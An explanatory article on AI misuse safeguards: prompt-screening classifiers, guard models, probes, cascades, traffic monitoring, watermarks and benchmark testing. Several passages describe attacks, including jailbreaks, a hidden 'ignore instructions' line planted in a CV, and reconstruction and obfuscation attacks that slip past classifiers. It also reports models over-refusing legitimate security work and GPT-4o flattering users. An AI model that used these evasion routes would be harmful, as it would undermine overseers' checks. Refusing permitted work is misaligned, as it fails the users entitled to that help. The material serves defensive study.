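# AI guardrails against misuse: prompt screening, API traffic monitoring and watermarking

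## Three guardrails and what each one sees

AI guardrails are measures that a company places around an AI model, separate from the model's training, to prevent or detect misuse. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers written requests. People use it through a chat page or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. Companies rely on three main kinds of guardrail. A prompt screen automatically checks a request, and often the reply, and allows, blocks or reroutes it. Traffic monitoring analyzes usage across many requests, sessions and accounts. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated content that a matching detector can find after the content has left the service.

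Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and some check who their customers are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers, which sort its traffic into permitted and forbidden. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering "defence in depth". No layer is strong enough to replace the others. The same review reports tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts.

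### One request, from sign-up to publication

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is a good test case. A vulnerability is a flaw that can let someone break into a system. Suppose two people send this request with the same code attached. One maintains the code for an online shop and wants to repair it, while the other has stolen a copy and wants to break into the shop's system.

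The provider can first try to tell them apart at sign-up. An ordinary account gives little information about its holder, so OpenAI now verifies the identity of people who want to do security work. With its model GPT-5.5, OpenAI applied standard safeguards by default and "more precise" ones to verified defenders, so the same request could get a different answer depending on the account. For a further programme, described in *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for extra identification and details of their professional use. OpenAI does not expect this to prevent all misuse. An identity check establishes who opened the account, but not what that person will do with it or who may later steal the password.

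Often the provider does not know who the user is, because the user reaches the model through another company's product. Anthropic lets business customers choose whether to pass on an identifier for each of their users, scrambled to protect privacy. Without it, a thousand people may look like one customer to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that OpenAI may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms. It also warns that OpenAI may limit the use of its most permissive models by customers whose data it does not retain.

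Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a prompt screen in AI Gateway, a product from the internet company Cloudflare that sits between an application and whichever model the application uses. The prompt goes first to Llama Guard, Meta's guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe). If Llama Guard finds a forbidden category, the gateway either logs a flag and lets the prompt through, or blocks it. In Liao's example, a user asks how to steal company data without detection. The gateway classifies this under non-violent crimes and returns an error, and the main model never receives the question. When a prompt passes, the gateway checks the model's reply the same way before the user gets it. Other services check the reply while the model is still writing, so they can cut it off midway.

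A screen of this kind works from the text of the exchange, which is identical for the shop's maintainer and the thief, so it would either let both through or block both.

The model itself can also refuse a request, so anyone measuring a guardrail from outside has to distinguish the model's refusals from the guardrail's blocks. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which tested eight models on 150 security requests, therefore sorts outcomes into four categories: the model refuses, helps but withholds the operational part, complies in full, or never answers because the provider blocked the request. Only the last outcome is caused by a guardrail in the sense used here.

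Traffic monitoring looks for misuse across a customer's exchanges, not just within one. Microsoft says that in its Azure OpenAI Service, classifiers label prompts and replies, and a second set of algorithms then checks each customer's record for how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Authorised employees may review what these steps flag and confirm or correct the label. Once the abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action. Customers approved for "modified" monitoring are exempt from the human review.

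API traffic monitoring may reveal a difference between the two users. Over a month, the maintainer might stay with one codebase and start asking for patches, while the thief moves on to the software of five other shops. Each request might look harmless on its own. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give a plainer example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, from Anthropic's work on models that operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from someone defrauding its advertisers, and the harm appears only when many requests are viewed together. But by the time a pattern has formed, the user already has the answers. A careful user can also spread the work over several accounts or providers so that none of them has the whole pattern.

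The provider adds the watermark while the model is generating its output. For text, this means slightly shifting the probabilities with which the model picks its next word. Somebody tests for the watermark later because, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains, outputs can circulate long after a model has produced them. If the thief posts the model's analysis on a forum, a detector might show that it came from a particular company's model, but not who asked for it, why, or whether it did any harm. There is nothing to test if the thief uses the analysis without sharing it.

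### Content, intent and anomaly

Providers would like to stop people with bad intentions, but none of the three guardrails measures intent. Prompt screens measure content, and traffic monitoring measures content and behaviour in bulk. People discussing misuse often infer intent from content or behaviour without justifying the inference.

Content can at least be graded by how useful it is to an attacker. *CyberDualEval* (2026) takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software and splits each into three phases of increasing usefulness. For an old flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites, the first phase is an explanation of how poor error handling could let the program write data outside its proper memory. The second is a proof of concept, a small input that crashes PHP and so shows that the flaw is real. The third is an exploit, which puts the flaw to use. This is a sensible scale of how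 dangerous a text is, but it does not separate the maintainer from the thief, because professionals also write exploits under contract to test their clients' defences.

The classifiers around Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 divide security requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Ransomware is prohibited. Penetration testing, meaning a break-in that the system's owner has ordered, is high-risk dual use. Anthropic writes that in this class the legitimate case differs from the harmful one by context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The classifiers cannot determine this, so Anthropic aims to block the whole class until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. Requests to find vulnerabilities are classified by difficulty. Flaws that other widely available models can find count as low-risk, and flaws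 that only top experts would find count as high-risk. This rule is based on what the answer would add to an attacker's existing means, regardless of who is asking.

A maintainer who explains that the work is authorised may still be refused. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate prompts from a sanctioned American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statement from those same prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

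We can't infer much from these figures about how often a current prompt screen errs, because the models date from 2024 and the refusals were their own. But a screen faces the same problem because it reads the same words. The suspicion is reasonable, since an intruder can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a defender can, which makes the claim weak evidence. This is a fair argument for checking identity at sign-up, where lying is at least harder.

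Monitoring can also look for anomalies, or unusual behaviour. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises those who build on language models to establish what normal use looks like and to log enough to spot departures from it. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls to other software can reveal one at an early stage. But even an unprecedented spike in a firm's traffic may only mean that it is auditing all its code in one weekend, and a thief who asks one modest question a day won't cause a spike.

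### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often mix up the names of two kinds of attack on these systems, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes it as an attack by the system's primary user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material they control and the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and doesn't need access to the model itself.

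David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks filters for known phrases help little, because an attacker can keep rewording the line.

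The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections affects how a provider should respond to an alarm. Closing the account makes sense after a jailbreak, because the account holder is the adversary. After an injection, the account holder is the victim, and the adversary may not have an account. The terms are not used consistently, however. The software developer Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user. Misuse by a provider's own customers mainly involves jailbreaks and plain requests that needed no trick.

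### Why none of this binds an open-weight user

All three guardrails are part of the service that runs a model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately and leave out the prompt screen. A company that hosts such a model for others can still screen their prompts.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. Open-weight models also have no central operator watching the traffic, and their release is irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and it restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million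 times a month.

Ordinary text watermarks fail for a related reason. They are added while the model chooses its words, and *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) points out that whoever runs the model controls that step and can switch the watermarking off. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tries to prevent this by building the watermark into the model's weights, where it is harder to remove.

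The International AI Safety Report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. So for a thief with the skill and equipment to run an open-weight model, a closed model's guardrails block only the capabilities that open-weight models don't have yet.

### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe how well a detector works: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

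The choice of threshold depends on which error is worse. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two rules. One maximises the sum of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases let through. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which catches every example in that collection, though a new harmful example may still score lower. Anthropic is similarly cautious. It blocks some requests that are probably harmless so as to miss fewer harmful ones, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

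Detectors also differ in quality, whatever the threshold. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested detectors on medical questions. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless questions but caught only 46% of the harmful ones.

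Whether a false-alarm rate of 1.3% is small depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. A hypothetical service might handle 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and use a far better detector than any of those three, one that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and falsely flags 0.05% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
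| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All | about 5,100 | about 9,994,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of about 5,100 flags, 95 are right, which is fewer than 2 in 100. In general, the share of flags that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *b* is tiny, there is so much harmless traffic that even a small *f* can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

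Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely improve the accuracy of the flags. A detector that caught all 100 would still be right in only about 2% of its flags. To be right half of the time, the service would have to cut false alarms about fiftyfold, to roughly one in 100,000 harmless exchanges. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. Most alarms can be false even when harmful traffic is not extremely rare. In a teaching example from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time on both hostile and harmless traffic, yet about 92% of alarms are false.

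The hypothetical detector is quite usable for automatic blocking. It stops 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 2,000, which is an irritation. But closing an account because of a single flag would be indefensible, since more than 98% of flagged exchanges are harmless.

Human review has a different problem, the labour it requires. At two minutes a flag, 5,100 flags take 170 hours to read. If the 10 million exchanges are one day's traffic, reading the flags would take 21 people a full working day. They would find 95 harmful exchanges among thousands of innocent ones and might well stop paying attention. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for network security, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, in which the operator waits for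 further signals before deciding whether to act.

Waiting works well if false alarms fall at random, but they probably don't. If they did, a harmless user of the invented service who sends 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of one or more flags, and only about one chance in 800 of two or more. Campbell and colleagues looked at the prompts closest in meaning to each prompt in their collection. The models had refused 32.7% of the neighbours of a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the neighbours of an answered one. Mistakes of this sort cluster around particular subjects, so people who work on those subjects run into more of them. The shop's maintainer, who asks about break-ins all day, may be flagged about as often as the thief.

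## How prompt screens are built

The simplest prompt screen blocks any request that contains a word from a forbidden list. This takes very little computing power, and anyone can see why a request was blocked. But an attacker can reword a request to avoid the list, and many harmless requests contain the same words.

A trained classifier can use the rest of a sentence to interpret a word, but it may still rely too heavily on single words. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes false alarms on "crack" as the name of a pastry, "coke" as a drink and "kill the lights". Much of the work on newer screens goes into correcting this overreliance.

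### Small classifiers

OpenAI's Moderation API lets developers check text for harmful content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how such classifiers are trained. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, sorted according to a written policy, and the classifier learns to separate the two groups. The policy is not part of the classifier's input, so it has to infer the rule from the examples. These classifiers are fast and cheap, but OpenAI has to retrain them when it changes the policy.

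Some detectors are very small. Bansal, in *Welcoming Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face Hub*, lists two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which looks for prompt injection and similar attacks. They have 86 million and 22 million parameters, while guard models often have billions. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small classifier that, in one pass, labels a text safe or unsafe, identifies the type of harm and any jailbreak technique, and recognises when a reply is a refusal. Its throughput is 16 times that of guard models at least 23 times its size. Its developers still list "benign trigger words" among the problems they have to fix.

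### Guard models

Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a typical call to the guard model in Cloudflare's gateway. The software puts the user's prompt, and optionally the reply, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code-running tools. The categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The model then writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, also accepts images, according to NVIDIA, which hosts it.

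A language model that gives a one-word verdict chooses the word by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of the verdict's first token can serve as a score for "unsafe", and the operator can set a threshold on it. An operator who uses only the written word accepts whatever threshold the maker's training produced. *RePolicy* (2026) tested several guards on records of AI agents at work, using the written verdicts of most of them but a score from Google's ShieldGemma.

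Many texts are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, so the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial". To find examples, the team made some models stricter than others by training them on different proportions of safe and unsafe texts. It then labelled a text controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed about it. The operator decides whether controversial texts count as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard also names the category of harm, and one of its categories, jailbreak, applies only to prompts.

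When Qwen3Guard classifies a reply, its output includes a line indicating whether the main model refused. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes WildGuard as also labeling refusals, in addition to harmful prompts and harmful replies. The same prompt can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer, and a guard that confuses the two will block appropriate refusals.

Most guard models come with a fixed list of hazards. *TRACE* (2026) compares a range of them and finds that no version of Llama Guard accepts categories defined by the operator. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard keeps to its built-in list even when the operator supplies a policy. Another guard, DynaGuard, applies the operator's rules and returns "pass" or "fail". Custom rules matter because the right rule depends on the service. For example, a discussion of malware can be appropriate in a tool for security researchers but not on a site offering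 mental health support.

*Shieldstral* (2026) turns every rule into a yes-or-no question. The operator writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and attaches a text or an image. The model, built on Mistral's Ministral-3B, produces a raw score *y* for the answer "yes" and *n* for "no", and the safety score is exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)). This score lies between 0 and 1, and content that scores above 0.5 counts as a violation. To make the model's answer depend on the question, its developers trained it on the same text with different questions. For example, a language model rewrote a harmless passage into one that described physical violence but no kidnapping, and the training data paired the new passage with one question about violence and another about kidnapping. A model that had only learned to detect unpleasant text would get one of the two wrong.

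OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard takes a whole written policy as input. It reasons through how the policy applies and returns a conclusion and its reasoning, so a developer can revise a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning takes time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

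*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard that writes the best case for a prompt being harmless, then the best case for its being harmful, and compares the two. It returns a label and, for unsafe prompts, the phrases that led to the decision. With an ambiguous request, it would still have to guess whether the maintainer or the thief was asking, because it has only the text to go on.

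A guard's written reasoning is not a dependable account of its decision either. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that some guards identified a harm in their reasoning but labelled the text safe, while others reasoned that a text was safe but labelled it unsafe. The paper's own guard, trained on examples in which the label follows from the reasoning, makes both errors less often. Anyone who keeps guard reasoning as an audit record should check that it matches the label.

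Prompt injection detectors look for dangerous text that may come from a web page or a tool rather than from the user. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard for this with 0.6 billion parameters. Its template includes a written policy that covers attempts to extract secret instructions and attempts to override the operator's rules, including through tool output. The guard's median response time is about 14 milliseconds. Speed is important because an AI agent may read dozens of documents during one task, and the guard must check each one.

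### Classifiers trained from a constitution

A company that wants to guard against chemical weapons has few real examples to train a classifier on, and it can't wait for more. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic generated the examples from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed and what is forbidden. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not (Anthropic, 2025). The rules about what is allowed matter as much as the prohibitions, because without them the classifier would be trained to treat chemistry itself as dangerous. They state, for instance, that explaining high-school chemistry is fine.

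Next, a language model writes requests that cover every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful material. Another model removes any refusals that appear among the requests.

These examples are too clean to resemble real attacks, so Anthropic translates them, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques. To reduce false alarms, it adds a large pool of harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

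The classifiers are language models that Anthropic trains further on this data. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply. The reply classifier gives a score after every token, predicting whether the complete reply will be harmful. Because a service can't take back a decision to stop a reply, Sharma and colleagues wanted to train on the highest score so far, not just the latest one. Doing this from the start was unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token at a time. They started with the ordinary scores and gradually shifted to the running maximum.

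The last step is to set the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The guarded system could flag at most 5% of single requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On WildChat's longer conversations, its false-alarm rate could exceed the unguarded model's by at most half a percentage point.

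The main advantage of this method is that it can be repeated. To change what it blocks, Anthropic edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. It did this in August 2026 after its biology classifier had blocked too many harmless questions (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic keeps its classifiers closed, but others have copied the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, is an open-weight guard for prompts that returns a verdict and a category. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. These are harder to tell apart from harmful requests than the Qwen team's example pair, "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". That pair trains a classifier not to treat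 "make" as a sign of harm, but the classifier can still label both prompts correctly by detecting the word "bomb".

Synthetic data can also train a classifier to rely on the wrong signal. Astroware built its second guard, HaloGuard 2.0, to check replies, but about 98% of the harmful replies in the first training set were harmful from the first token. A classifier could do well on this data by looking at the prompt and ignoring the reply, and HaloGuard 2.0 did so. When Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it on 106,043 more replies, in which about half of the harmful ones became harmful partway through, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Other output classifiers could have the same flaw, and ordinary test sets may not reveal it.

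### Why the separate checks gave way

Anthropic's 2025 system checked the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together, so the prompt looks innocent. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so heavily that it makes no sense without the prompt, and a classifier that checks only the reply may miss the harm.

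An exchange classifier closes this gap by judging the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking as the model writes, a batch of tokens at a time. Coded language is easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the text that set up the code. Reconstruction attacks are easier to catch because the pieces come together once the model starts to answer. Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing prompt classifier on the whole exchange, without needing a new kind of training.

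In tests with human attackers, this change roughly halved the rate of serious breaches. It also meant the screen needed 50% more computing power, because the earlier system had used a smaller model to check replies.

### Paying for the second look

A cascade saves compute by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a heavier one only on the exchanges the first one flags. A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the second. Anthropic compares this to escalating a case to a manager. The first stage can therefore be much less precise than a classifier that blocks requests by itself.

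Suppose that a check by the second stage costs 1 unit. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third of that, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. The average cost of an exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first stage costs less per run, but it accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or about 77% of the total cost, because it runs on every exchange. Halving its cost per run would save about 0.17 units per exchange, while halving the number of escalations would save 0.05.

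Overall, this cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer and better optimised second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, and adding the first stage accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

In a cascade, the more compute-intensive second classifier checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch an attack that the first one misses. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected from its own testers, but that classifier might still miss an attack unlike any of those.

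OpenAI divides the work differently. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small classifier first checks only whether the text is about the subject. If it is, the text goes to a larger model, Safety Reasoner, which applies the detailed policy. The first stage seems harder to fool this way, since an attacker has to hide the topic and not just the harm, but harmless text such as biology homework also goes to the second stage. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It says that when a model is new, it is often stricter and uses more computing power.

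A single model can also work as a cascade. The guard in *SingGuard* (2026) first writes a one-word label. If its confidence in the label is below a threshold, it continues writing, works through the policy and gives a reviewed answer.

### Linear probes

The cheapest first stage uses work that the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The model uses these to choose the next token and normally discards them afterwards. A linear probe reads them first and calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

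*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *k*)

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight from the list *w*, then adds up the results and a constant *k* to get a raw score *z*ₜ, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 3 becomes about 95%. Training finds the weights and the constant.

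Running a probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on all 46 layers of a Google model, each with 4,096 activations. The probe requires about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters requires about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

A basic probe has two weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to deal with each. One is that a single odd token can produce a high score and stop a harmless reply. They therefore average the raw scores over a sliding window of the latest 16 tokens:

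*m*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

An isolated spike now has little effect on the average, while a harmful passage keeps it high. In the live system, Anthropic uses a slightly different average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

Lenin and colleagues object that a rule based on window averages can't react to a harmful answer of one to three tokens, and that most tests don't reveal this because they contain few such answers. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The objection is valid for a general-purpose guard, because "yes" can be a harmful answer. It matters less for weapons, where any answer useful to an attacker is likely to be long.

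The other weakness is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and then one turns harmful. In ordinary training, that paragraph is labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of harm, when the correct figure is close to zero.

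Cunningham and colleagues fix this by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. The error at token *t* gets the weight

*u*ₜ = exp(*m*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*m*ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens *s* in the exchange and τ controls how uneven the weights are. They set τ to 1, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can now score the harmless paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, even when the exchange later turns bad. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, a confident score for harm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. This matches how the service works, since one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply. Each of the two changes made the probe better at catching attacks, and together they worked best.

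HaloGuard 2.0 addresses the same problem through its training data. Each harmful reply is marked where the harm begins, and the tokens before that point count as safe. This is more direct, but it requires finding the right point in each reply. For the later batch of training data, Lenin and colleagues chose the point when they generated the reply.

A cascade needs much less compute when its first stage is a probe. In Anthropic's final design, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the probe uses almost no compute, the average is 0.055 units instead of 0.43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

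| System | Cost, with separate checks = 100 | Traffic reaching a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | – |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | – |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier does. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

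The probe also contributes to the final decision. The probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers are, so combining them catches attacks that either alone would miss. For escalated exchanges, Anthropic adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, which is plausible but doesn't mean that they can't manipulate the activations.

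Probes have practical limits. The probe in this system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company that uses a model through someone else's API can't run a probe because it doesn't receive the activations, so it has to use an external guard.

### What happens after a flag

A guard only produces a signal. The software around it sets the response, which largely determines how much harm a false alarm causes.

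The bluntest response is to refuse the request before the main model starts to answer. If the problem appears only in the reply, the service can stop the model midway. Users usually see a reply as the model writes it, so checking only the finished text is too late, and holding the text back until it has been checked makes everyone wait. But the opening of a reply is often ambiguous, and Lenin and colleagues point out that the same first words may lead to a refusal, a textbook summary or a set of instructions. The service therefore risks cutting off a textbook summary if it stops the model too soon, and showing the user some of the instructions if it waits until it is certain.

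The system also has to stop a reply once the classifier flags it. During one of Anthropic's red-teaming programmes, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

Falling back to a weaker model is gentler than refusing a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how this works for the Fable series. When a classifier flags a request about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models, the less capable Opus 5 answers it. Flagged requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. This is a sensible compromise for a screen that can't tell the maintainer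 from the thief, because the maintainer still gets some help and the thief gets only what the weaker model's own safeguards allow.

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning without offering fallback. Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason instead of an answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may trigger a block without having typed anything suspicious. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply, to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive. It does this only in the categories where it says false alarms are rarest.

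A service can also examine a reply after it finishes, though by then the user already has the answer, as with traffic monitoring. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way so that users don't have to wait but OpenAI can still intervene. The most serious or doubtful cases may then go to human reviewers.

### Setting the safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. It also blocks a safety margin of requests that fall just beyond these and are probably harmless.

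The margin exists because a classifier makes mistakes, especially near its boundary. Because the margin separates that boundary from the harmful requests, a small error will probably let through only a harmless one. The margin also helps against minor jailbreaks, since a trick that barely gets past the classifier may work only for requests in the margin. Anthropic put the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category.

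This argument assumes that a disguise makes a request look only slightly less dangerous. If an attacker can make a very dangerous request look ordinary, the margin won't catch it. The classifier therefore still needs training on disguised requests, even with a wider margin.

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by fixing the number of false alarms they would tolerate and catching as many attacks as they could within that limit. With a safety margin, Anthropic instead starts from the harm it wants to prevent and accepts the false alarms that follow. This makes sense where one successful attack could be catastrophic and a weaker model can handle the blocked requests. It would be hard to justify for something like insults, where a miss does limited harm.

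A provider can narrow the margin by moving the threshold, but it will then miss more harmful requests, so it is better to improve the classifier. In the August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because harmless and harmful work in these fields can involve the same steps, which a more precise classifier can't change. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the pathogen it protects against.

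## Tests of prompt screens on labelled prompts

In the simplest test of a prompt screen, researchers label a fixed set of prompts as harmful or harmless, run the screen on them and compare its output with the labels. This gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, so most published figures about guard models come from them.

Many papers merge the two rates into one number. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

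F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Both numbers depend on the mix of prompts as well as the screen. If a set has no harmless prompts, a screen that flags everything gets a perfect F1.

### The public sets

Some public test sets, such as HarmBench, consist of plain harmful requests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. TrustAIRLab's collection holds jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023, and ToxicChat holds real conversations with a chatbot. A guard's score can vary widely between sets. Wang and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 98.9 out of 100 on HarmBench's prompts and 53.1 on ToxicChat's. HarmBench has no harmless requests, so false alarms couldn't lower the first score.

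Other sets test for over-blocking, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest and OR-Bench are the best known. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares 35 guards and gives a median false-alarm rate of 10.0% on XSTest and 58.3% on the hard part of OR-Bench. These rates don't measure how much of a service's harmless traffic a typical guard would block, because few ordinary prompts sound this dangerous.

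NotInject does the same for prompt injection, with 339 harmless samples that contain words common in attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which tests its author's own tool, adding one more detector raised the number of false alarms on NotInject from three to thirteen.

Developers can also train a detector on harmless look-alikes. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), this training nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes that researchers had curated, but many remained on harmless text from outside sources. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the outside text. A good score on an over-blocking set may therefore mean only that the developer trained the detector for that kind of set.

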